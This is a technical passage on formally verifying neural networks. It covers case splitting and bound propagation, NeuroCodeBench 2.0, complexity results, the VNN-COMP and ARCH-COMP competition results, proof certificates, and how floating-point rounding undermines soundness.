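The quickest method is to bound one step at a time. Since s lies between −1 and 1, u lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for t and v, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it doesn't account for t always being −s, which means that u and v can't both be 1. Specialised network verifiers use refined versions of this calculation, known as bound propagation.

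Splitting on the signs of s and t keeps the connection between them:

| Case | y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|
| s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0 | (a − b) + (b − a) | 0 |
| s ≥ 0 and t < 0 | a − b | 1 |
| s < 0 and t ≥ 0 | b − a | 1 |
| s < 0 and t < 0 | Impossible, because t = −s | None |

Within each case the maxima disappear, leaving only linear arithmetic, which solvers handle well. In every possible case y ≤ 1, so the property holds.

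Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n of them. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. Checking them all at a billion billion cases a second would take more than 10^64 years.

Many combinations of signs can never occur, as in the last row of the table. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on at a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than the roughly 10^15 combinations of 50 signs. But each later layer can divide every region again in the same way, so the upper bound for the whole network is still about 2 × 10^38 regions.

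A solver can also discard many cases at once. If it finds that two particular ReLUs can't both be active, it can skip every case where they both are. How much work this saves depends on the network and the property.

### Nowhere to cut the network

The AVR team also had routines that were too long for a prover, so they cut them into blocks with short contracts. The same method works on the two-ReLU network. After the fourth step, a person could assert that u and v are both at most 1 and that at least one of them is 0. The postcondition follows immediately, and the last step can be checked without referring to a or b. This assertion is easy to find because the network has an obvious purpose, to compute the distance between a and b.

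Training rarely produces such tidy weights. It might instead have produced

```
y = ReLU(0.9a − 0.8b) + ReLU(0.9b − 0.7a)
```

Here y never exceeds 0.9, so the property still holds, but the assertion fails because a = b = 1 gives u = 0.1 and v = 0.2. A person would have to find a replacement, and the obvious candidate, u + v ≤ 1, only restates the postcondition. For a layer of 50 neurons (weighted sums with their ReLUs), there is usually no obvious candidate, because nothing in training makes neurons take on roles that can be written in a line of logic.

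A correct assertion does exist at every point in the network. It is the weakest precondition of the remaining layers, which describes exactly which values of the current layer lead to an acceptable output. But written out, it can contain every case of those layers, so splitting the network there saves no verification work. Splitting the AVR code into blocks helped because each block's contract was much simpler than the code inside it.

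The other techniques from the assembly proofs run into similar problems. Moerman's filter dropped hypotheses irrelevant to a goal, but in a typical layer every sum depends on every output of the previous layer. Ghost arguments let a person supply a value that the prover cannot easily derive, but nobody has such values for hidden neurons. A relational proof needs a simpler program that already has the desired property.

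Loop invariants still work for the loops that add up the products, but they prove only properties that hold for all weights, and whether y ≤ 1 holds depends on the weights.

### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing program verifiers work on neural-network code. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, each with an assertion about its output. The assertion always holds in 450 of them and fails for some input in the other 462. The researchers established nearly all of these results independently of the tools they tested. The programs range from single activation functions, such as ReLU, to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

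Eight verifiers each had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, a verifier gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%. For the rest, it ran out of time or memory, or stopped without an answer.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarm | Missed violation | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
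| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo's ten missed violations are the most dangerous errors, because it reported faulty programs as safe. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but the engineer can often detect it by running the program on the input that supposedly violates the assertion. The researchers did this with some of CBMC's false alarms, and the assertions held.

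The verifiers did much worse on larger problems. The average verifier correctly answered 42% of the questions about single layers with only 2 to 10 inputs, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. It correctly answered 3% for a group of small controllers and none for networks that estimate probabilities.

About three-quarters of the wrong answers concerned single functions and layers, which should be the easiest cases. Many of these programs call functions such as the exponential, and the C standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation. CBMC often lets such a function return any number in a plausible range, so it reports violations that can't happen. When Manino and colleagues added source code for the functions from MUSL, an open-source C library, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while the number of correct answers hardly changed.

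Some surprising violations are real. The activation function SoftSign computes x/(1 + |x|), and over the real numbers a larger x always gives a larger result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes gives a smaller one:

```
x = 15               SoftSign(x) = 0.9375
x = 15.00000286...   SoftSign(x) = 0.93749994...
```

The cause is the addition in the denominator. Neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far apart above 16 as just below it. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number above 16 that is rounded up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient slightly too small. A proof of monotonicity over the real numbers would be correct but would not apply to this program.

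### What annotations could change

An engineer gives these eight automated verifiers a program and an assertion, but doesn't have to write contracts or cuts. CBMC and ESBMC, for example, unroll the loops and turn the program into formulas for a solver. An annotated deductive proof like the one for X25519 might therefore succeed on programs that these verifiers could not handle.

One category of the benchmark contains networks designed so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If each of k inputs changes by at most 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.1·√k. The safe programs in the category were constructed using this argument. A person could give it to a deductive verifier as a contract for each layer, with an allowance for rounding. The automated tools had no such contract and solved an average of 9.8% of the category. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 programs. Once the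 layers had more than four neurons, it found some violations but completed no proofs.

The benchmark's Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns, allow another shortcut. Their outputs never fall when an input rises, so two runs, one on the lowest permitted inputs and one on the highest, are enough to find the whole range of outputs. The average verifier succeeded on the same question 5.9% of the time.

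The scores are a fair measure of what an engineer gets from running the verifiers automatically, but they understate what annotations could do for a network with a known structure. Annotations would help much less with an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows which ones to write.

### Results since 2018

The verifiers have not improved steadily. Manino and colleagues also ran the versions of ESBMC that entered SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, from 2018 to 2026. Some of the results on the 912 programs are as follows:

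| Version of ESBMC | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The high numbers for 2022 and 2023 came from a faulty implementation of one of ESBMC's proof methods. ESBMC's developers discovered the fault only after the release of the first version of the benchmark. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) had used that version to expose wrong answers from six verifiers. The 2026 version of ESBMC gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on 798 programs.

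NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the official SV-COMP tasks in 2026. Some verifiers' results on it have improved since, though less dramatically than they did after the first version joined the 2024 competition.

The competition awards 2 points for a correct proof and deducts 32 for declaring a faulty program safe (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). For many programs, a tool must also supply a witness, evidence that a separate program can check. But the competition supports no witness format for correctness in its floating-point category, so users have to trust a "safe" verdict there.

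For now, these tools make sense for activation functions and small layers, with the source code of the maths library included. An engineer should run any reported violation to see whether it is real. Larger networks need purpose-built verifiers.

### Encoding a logic puzzle in ReLUs

Better engineering will help, but there are also theoretical limits on how fast any verifier can be. The best-known limit comes from satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. For SAT, the certificate is the list of values. SAT is also NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Every known algorithm for SAT takes exponential time on some formulas.

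A ReLU network can encode any such formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Manino and colleagues used these building blocks, shown here for two terms:

```
x is 0 or 1:    x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0      for x between 0 and 1
not x:          1 − x
x1 or x2:       1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
z1 and z2:      z1 + z2 − 1 = 1
```

For example, exactly one of p and q is true if "p or q" holds and "not p or not q" holds too. Combining the blocks gives

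```
y = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p + q − 1)
```

If p is 1 and q is 0, both ReLUs return 0 and y is 1. If p and q are both 0 or both 1, one ReLU returns 1 and y is 0. The inputs p = q = 0.5 also give y = 1, so the encoding needs the first building block to rule out values between 0 and 1.

This network can output 1 under those conditions exactly when the formula has a solution. The translation works for formulas of any size and adds roughly one ReLU per clause and one per variable, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every SAT problem.

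Network verification is also in NP if the conditions on the inputs and outputs are linear. A list of which ReLUs are active can serve as the certificate. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether a violating input exists. Sälzer and Lange used this argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) to repair a gap in the original proof by Katz and colleagues, who had guessed an input without showing that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits.

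They also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights are restricted to three values (one negative, zero and one positive). For any fixed number of ReLUs, however, it can be solved in polynomial time.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result that rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. A particular network may still be easy to verify. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle large formulas from industry.

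It also doesn't explain all the failures on NeuroCodeBench, which includes 96 networks built from formulas in this way. ESBMC solved all 12 of those with five variables, but only 4 of the 12 with eight. Eight variables have only 256 combinations of true and false, which a simple program could try almost instantly. The more likely obstacle is the translation into C, because the solver then has to reason about the individual bits of many 32-bit additions and multiplications.

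The difficulty of verification depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of ReLUs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, as the number of inputs grows, enumerating the regions is essentially the best method in the worst case. A controller with five inputs therefore has an advantage over an image classifier with thousands of pixels.

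### Quantised networks

Many networks are quantised, meaning they run on small integers instead of real numbers, and verifying them appears to be harder. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying the exact, bit-by-bit behaviour of a quantised network is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

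The theorem applies to specifications that can refer to individual bits, and it treats the number of bits per value as part of the problem statement. The number 1,000,000 can be written in seven digits, but a single value of that width takes a million bits to write out. An input that violates the property may therefore be exponentially longer than the problem statement, so it can't serve as a short certificate. The proof uses this by packing whole truth tables into single numbers.

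Real chips use fixed widths such as 8 bits. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that deciding whether a network already quantised to a given format can violate its specification is NP-complete, even if the specification refers to individual bits. The certificate is the violating input, which a computer can check by running the network. If the specification is linear, the problem stays NP-complete even when the width is part of the question. Verifying an 8-bit network is therefore in the same complexity class as before.

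Tools that verify networks over the real numbers work less well on quantised networks. Over the real numbers, an active ReLU is a straight line, so fixing the sign of each ReLU's input leaves only linear arithmetic. Rounding turns that line into a staircase, and Henzinger and colleagues point out that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits, so fixing the signs no longer removes the difficulty. Their improved encoding made solver-based verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools for quantised networks, but it could not change the worst case.

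### Transformers

Language models use transformers, which complicate verification because the input can have any length and each position in the text can draw on others. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. Most verification tasks contain this question. For example, proving that a filter never accepts a forbidden message requires showing that no text is both forbidden and accepted.

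For a common theoretical model with unlimited precision, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every transformer. It stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Fixed-width arithmetic makes it decidable, but Sälzer and colleagues proved that it can still be NEXPTIME-hard. Even checking a proposed answer to such a problem takes exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that these problems lie outside NP, whereas the difficulty of SAT rests on an unproved conjecture.

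Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, reached a similar conclusion for a different simplified model, in which each position attends to exactly one other. They showed that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, so some cases need exponential memory. These problems are so hard because a small transformer can check a very long count. The shortest text accepted by a transformer of size polynomial in N can have a length on the order of 2^(2^N), which is about 10^308 for N = 10.

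The undecidability result doesn't apply to a deployed language model, because the model has a maximum text length. With a limit of n tokens, Sälzer and colleagues found that the problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured by the number of digits in n. The search is still enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

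### Finite but out of reach

A network with a fixed input size has finitely many possible inputs when it runs on a real chip, so in principle a computer can check any property by trying them all.

Trying every possible input is occasionally practical. NeuroCodeBench contains 16 networks that approximate a curve and have only one input. They were trained on the range from −2 to 3, which contains about 2.15 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers. Manino and colleagues ran each network on all of them to find its largest error, and used the results to write 96 assertions with known answers. The average verifier solved 6.6% of these. At a million runs a second, trying every input takes about 36 minutes per network, but adding a second input over the same range would increase that to almost 150,000 years.

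The size of the input space doesn't by itself determine how hard a proof is. A network with 64 one-byte inputs has 2^512 possible inputs, as many as the 256-bit multiplication in the X25519 library. The multiplication has a manageable proof because Karatsuba's identity holds for all numbers. Training doesn't produce such an identity for the network, so a verifier may have to check a huge number of cases separately, even when the property being verified is true.

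## Using verifiers built for neural networks

Verifiers designed for neural networks face the same explosion of cases as general program verifiers. They handle it better because they split into cases only when necessary and use quickly computed bounds to settle many cases at once.

### Reluplex and lazy splitting

In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex, a tool they had written. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and at first ignores the connection between them. Once the simplex method has found values that satisfy all the linear conditions, Reluplex checks whether each output equals max(0, input). If an output doesn't, Reluplex adjusts either that output or its input and solves again. It splits a ReLU into an active and an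 inactive case only if that ReLU keeps failing the check.

Reluplex could search for inputs a and b between 0 and 1 for which the network y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) gives y ≥ 1.1. Its first candidate might be a = b = 0 with ReLU outputs of 1 and 0.1, although both outputs should be 0. No repair can succeed, so Reluplex eventually splits on the sign of a − b. The sign determines whether each ReLU is active, so Reluplex needs only two cases instead of four to rule out y ≥ 1.1.

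Some of the original ACAS Xu questions took days to answer, and runs on others never finished. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three tools answered all 186 questions in the competition's ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

### Bounding a ReLU with straight lines

Interval bound propagation, which bounds this network one step at a time, gives only y ≤ 2. Linear bound propagation gives a tighter bound because it bounds each step with a linear function of the inputs, which preserves the relationship between a − b and b − a.

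If the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

```
ReLU(x)  ≤  u·(x − l) / (u − l)
```

The right-hand side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For l = −1 and u = 1 it is (x + 1)/2, which is exact at both ends and too high by 1/2 at x = 0. In the example, a − b and b − a both lie between −1 and 1, so

```
y  ≤  (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2  =  1
```

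The inputs cancel, which proves the property without any splitting.

Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so a poor choice of slope can weaken the result but not make it wrong. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes step by step to tighten the final result, much as training adjusts weights. Other tools use many-sided shapes such as zonotopes to track whole sets of values through the network.

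### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too weak, a verifier can split a ReLU's range at zero. On [−1, 0] the output is 0, and on [0, 1] it is x, so the error of up to 1/2 disappears. Branch and bound repeats this process. It calculates bounds for the whole problem, splits the problem if they don't prove the property, and treats each part the same way. It drops a part once the bounds prove the property there, and stops if it finds an input that violates the property.

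This also works on the less tidy network y = ReLU(0.9a − 0.8b) + ReLU(0.9b − 0.7a), whose true maximum is 0.9. The bounds are as follows:

```
intervals:               y ≤ 0.9 + 0.9                       =  1.8
linear bounds:           y ≤ 0.083a + 0.083b + 0.817         ≤  0.983
after one split:
  if 0.9a − 0.8b ≥ 0:    y ≤ 0.506a − 0.294b + 0.394         ≤  0.9
  if 0.9a − 0.8b < 0:    y ≤ 0.506b − 0.394a + 0.394         ≤  0.9
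```

Linear bounds prove y ≤ 1 immediately, and a single split gives the exact maximum. In a deep network, the errors in these bounds build up from layer to layer, so a proof may need a huge number of splits. GPUs help because they can bound many parts at once. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now all seem to combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU.

The difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can receive both positive and negative inputs, across the network's permitted inputs, than on the total number of ReLUs. If a ReLU's input always lies between 2 and 4, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and the verifier never has to split it into two cases. The Relusplitter benchmark exploits this by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. For example, a ReLU whose input x stays between 0 and 2 returns x, and so does 1 +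 ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x). The rewrite replaces a ReLU that never needs splitting with two that may.

### VNN-COMP 2025

The main test of these tools is the annual VNN-COMP competition. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related questions. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones.

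A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none if it fails to answer, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Despite the large penalty, a tool that guessed would still gain points on average if more than 93.75% of its guesses were correct.

The results for the regular benchmarks are below. The last two columns count wrong answers under two different rules for accepting counterexamples.

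| Tool | Official score | Questions answered (of 2,699) | Wrong, official rule | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so if one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, because of rounding. The official ranking required an exact violation on the organisers' computer. A second set of results allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

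Some tools score very differently under the two rules. The SoundnessBench benchmark had 50 questions, each with a hidden violation. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, but NeuralSAT reported false proofs for 12 of the questions and CORA for 18. These false proofs earned points under the official rule, while the tolerance reduced both tools' scores on the benchmark to zero.

On the 200 questions about CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 violations. These add up to 219, so the tools must have disagreed on at least 19 questions. NNV still officially came first on that benchmark, but its score fell to zero with the tolerance. For larger networks, NNV has a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. SobolBox is openly based on sampling, so its "proofs" are only well-supported guesses. For anyone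 who needs a guarantee, a tool's method and wrong answers therefore matter as well as its rank.

### The July 2026 edition

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, ahead of 12 other tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition had grown to 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 questions in all.

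Second place went to a new entrant, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built with Claude Code in two months. AI can evidently produce a competitive verifier quickly, but users then have to trust a large amount of new code unless something else checks the verifier's answers.

The organisers also changed the rule for counterexamples, so the input must now meet the precondition exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that reported a proof lose none. Two tools can therefore still both score points for contradictory answers to a borderline question.

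VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's specification language, can express non-linear conditions and comparisons between networks or between runs of one network. One of the new benchmarks uses it to test monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks.

### How large a network the tools can handle

α,β-CROWN's results in 2025 show that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | What may vary | Answered |
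|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Distances, angles and speeds, over wide ranges | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel value to all of them | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | The camera's position or angle, very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Every pixel, slightly | 175 of 200 |
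| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Every pixel, slightly | 129 of 200 |
| Relusplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | As in the original questions | 171 of 220 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 |

How hard a network is to verify depends most on how far the permitted inputs spread. α,β-CROWN resolved every query about VGG-16, which has about 13.6 million ReLUs, but left 27 of 180 queries unresolved on a benchmark whose networks have only seven layers of 250 ReLUs. In MetaRoom, the camera may move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so only a few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

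The success rates for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers also understate what the tools can do, because these benchmarks leave out the questions that simple linear bounds could settle.

Results for whole test sets are a fairer guide to useful perturbation sizes. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 questions per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The table gives the result for the better of two networks in each setting. A perturbation of 2/255 means every colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by up to 2.

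| Images | Permitted change | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Even the larger change would be hard for a person to notice, but the classifier that could withstand it got more than 40% of the original pictures wrong.

### One neighbourhood or the whole input space

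A figure such as 66% applies only to the test images, because each proof covers one image and its immediate surroundings. A new image needs a new proof, and covering every possible image this way is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of 2/255 in either direction spans about 1.6% of each value's range, so full coverage would take more than 10^5500 proofs.

Verifiers can realistically prove properties over the whole input space of a small controller with few inputs. Dividing each of ACAS Xu's five inputs into 64 intervals gives about a billion boxes, and a verifier can merge most of them where its bounds are good. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety condition holds in every state of a bounded region, for systems with two to six state variables and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN resolved all 12 cases, proving the condition in six and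 finding violations in the other six.

### Transformers and language models

The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved for 125 of the benchmark's 200 pictures that the classification stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

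The closest benchmark for language is safeNLP, which concerns filters that recognise certain kinds of message, such as users asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs classifies a 30-number version of that list. To build a question, the researchers vary a sentence by changing its spelling or having another language model reword it, then draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

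α,β-CROWN answered all 1,080 questions in 2025, finding that the property held in 433 and failed in 647. These proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that converts the sentences. A rewording that nobody generated may also fall outside the box. None of the 2025 benchmarks concerned the text that a language model writes.

### Networks inside control loops

A controller's output changes the state of a machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Verifiers for such systems calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. The set is usually slightly too large, and the excess grows with each step. If every step made the set 5% too wide, it would be about 11 times too wide after 50 steps and about 40 billion times too wide after 500.

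Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind. The controllers have at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP. Some of the results were as follows:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Cruise control for 5 seconds while the car in front slows down | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
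| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | CORA proved it in 33 seconds; CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes; JuliaReach succeeded only for a much smaller range of starting states |
| Pole balancing on a cart, with 500 control steps | CORA proved it for a smaller range of starting states; CROWN-Reach couldn't decide |
| Spacecraft docking under a speed limit that depends on distance | No tool proved it |

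In the docking problem, simulations suggest the controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is non-linear.

The tools also gave conflicting results for a pendulum. Three proved that it reaches the required angles in time, while immrax found that it doesn't. Both results can be correct, because immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas in the problem statement it acts every 0.05 seconds.

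The cruise-control result covers only five seconds of driving, whereas Teuber and colleagues' loop invariant covers a drive of any length. Computing a reachable set doesn't require an invariant, so this method suits tasks that end after a short time.

### Rejoining deductive verification

Engineers can treat a network as a subroutine in a larger proof, with a contract that the network verifier has to prove. They then need a safe way to pass questions and answers between the network verifier and the tool used for the rest of the proof.

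CAISAR is built on Why3, the platform used for the X25519 proof. Engineers write a property in Why3's language and refer to the network by its file. CAISAR reduces the property to queries about the network and sends them to verifiers such as PyRAT. Engineers can use the same specification with several verifiers and compare the results without rewriting the property for each one.

Vehicle is a specification language that handles differences in units between a proof and a neural network. A proof about a car uses metres, while the car's network may take distances scaled to between 0 and 1. If the longest distance is 100 metres, a gap of 5 metres becomes 0.05, and an engineer who forgets the conversion verifies the wrong region of inputs. Vehicle lets engineers write the property in the units of the problem, then translates it into queries for a network verifier and a statement that a proof assistant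 can use. The proof assistant accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, as Rocq did in the vancomycin proof.

Certificates can remove the need for this trust. A counterexample is already easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. A proof by branch and bound can be made checkable too, if the verifier records why each case is impossible or safe. In the case 0.9a − 0.8b < 0 from the earlier example, two multipliers are enough:

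```
y   ≤  0.50625·b − 0.39375·a + 0.39375
b   ≤  1          multiply by 0.50625
−a  ≤  0          multiply by 0.39375
adding all three:     y ≤ 0.9
```

The checker only has to multiply and add, then confirm that the cases cover every input and that each straight-line bound is valid. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or chose its splits. If NeuralSAT and CORA had been required to supply certificates for their false proofs in SoundnessBench, a sound checker would have rejected those certificates. Kaulen and colleagues list requiring certificates as a long-term goal for the competition.

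The obstacle is the size of the proof, since one with a million cases needs a million such records. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for removing steps that a proof doesn't need. The best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but added 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

TorchLean, which appeared in February 2026, defines neural networks within the proof assistant Lean. It uses the same formal definition to run a network and to prove properties of it. It also includes a model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and supports interval and linear bounds, with certificates that Lean can check.

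The four approaches change the trusted base in different ways:

| Approach | No longer trusted | Still trusted or newly added |
|---|---|---|
| CAISAR | Separate hand-written versions of the property for each verifier | CAISAR's translation, Why3 and the network verifier |
| Vehicle | Hand conversion of units, and hand copying of results into the proof assistant | Vehicle's translation and the network verifier |
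| Certificates | The verifier's search and its choice of bounds | The checker, and the translation of the network and property into formulas |
| TorchLean | The match between the network that Lean runs and the one it reasons about | Lean, the import of the weights, and any other software that runs the network in practice |

An engineer could combine these approaches, for example by stating the property in Vehicle and using a certificate to check the verifier's answer. With any of them, the engineer still has to show that the deployed program computes the same function as the network in the proof.

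## When the running network differs from the verified one

Most network verifiers prove a property of a network with fixed weights and exact real-number arithmetic. The deployed program rounds its results, and engineers may later replace its weights. Either difference can make the running network violate the proved property.

### A sum with two answers

The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. The order of the additions also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 equals 1 in both formats. A network's output depends on thousands of such sums, and the order of the additions varies with the software library, the hardware and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together).

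*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can give. Many verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up to account for rounding in their own calculations, but this makes them only theoretically sound.

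The difference shows up when a program adds 1, 1, 2^24 and −2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic:

```
order of additions         program's result     interval bounds
1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24        2                    from 2 to 2
2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24        0                    from 0 to 4
```

In the first order every step is exact, so the interval contains only the exact sum, 2. If the verifier uses this order and the program uses the second, the program returns 0, which the verifier has ruled out. The verifier is still theoretically sound, because its interval contains the exact sum.

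Szász and colleagues proved that if a deployment may add numbers in any order, some input and some order will produce an output outside the interval bounds. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to intervals. A verifier could get a safe lower bound by following the order that gives the smallest result, but nobody knows a quick way to find that order. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work, and the researchers suspect the general problem is NP-hard.

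They also tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on image classifiers deliberately made sensitive to precision or the order of additions. One classifier labelled 98.11% of its test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. For another, running on a GPU in PyTorch, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 made the same difference. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of these networks as robust.

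| Network is sensitive to | Configurations that failed (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 0 |
| Order of additions, harder case | 6 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 10 |

The researchers saw no misbehaviour in the hardest case across the eight combinations of library, processor and batch size they tried, so that failure is theoretical so far. The precision failure can occur in practice because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common.

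### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

These networks were designed to fail, and ordinary ones are far less sensitive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a robustness checker formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. A search for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers found none at the usual perturbation sizes. False certificates did exist for much smaller perturbations, totalling at most about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic.

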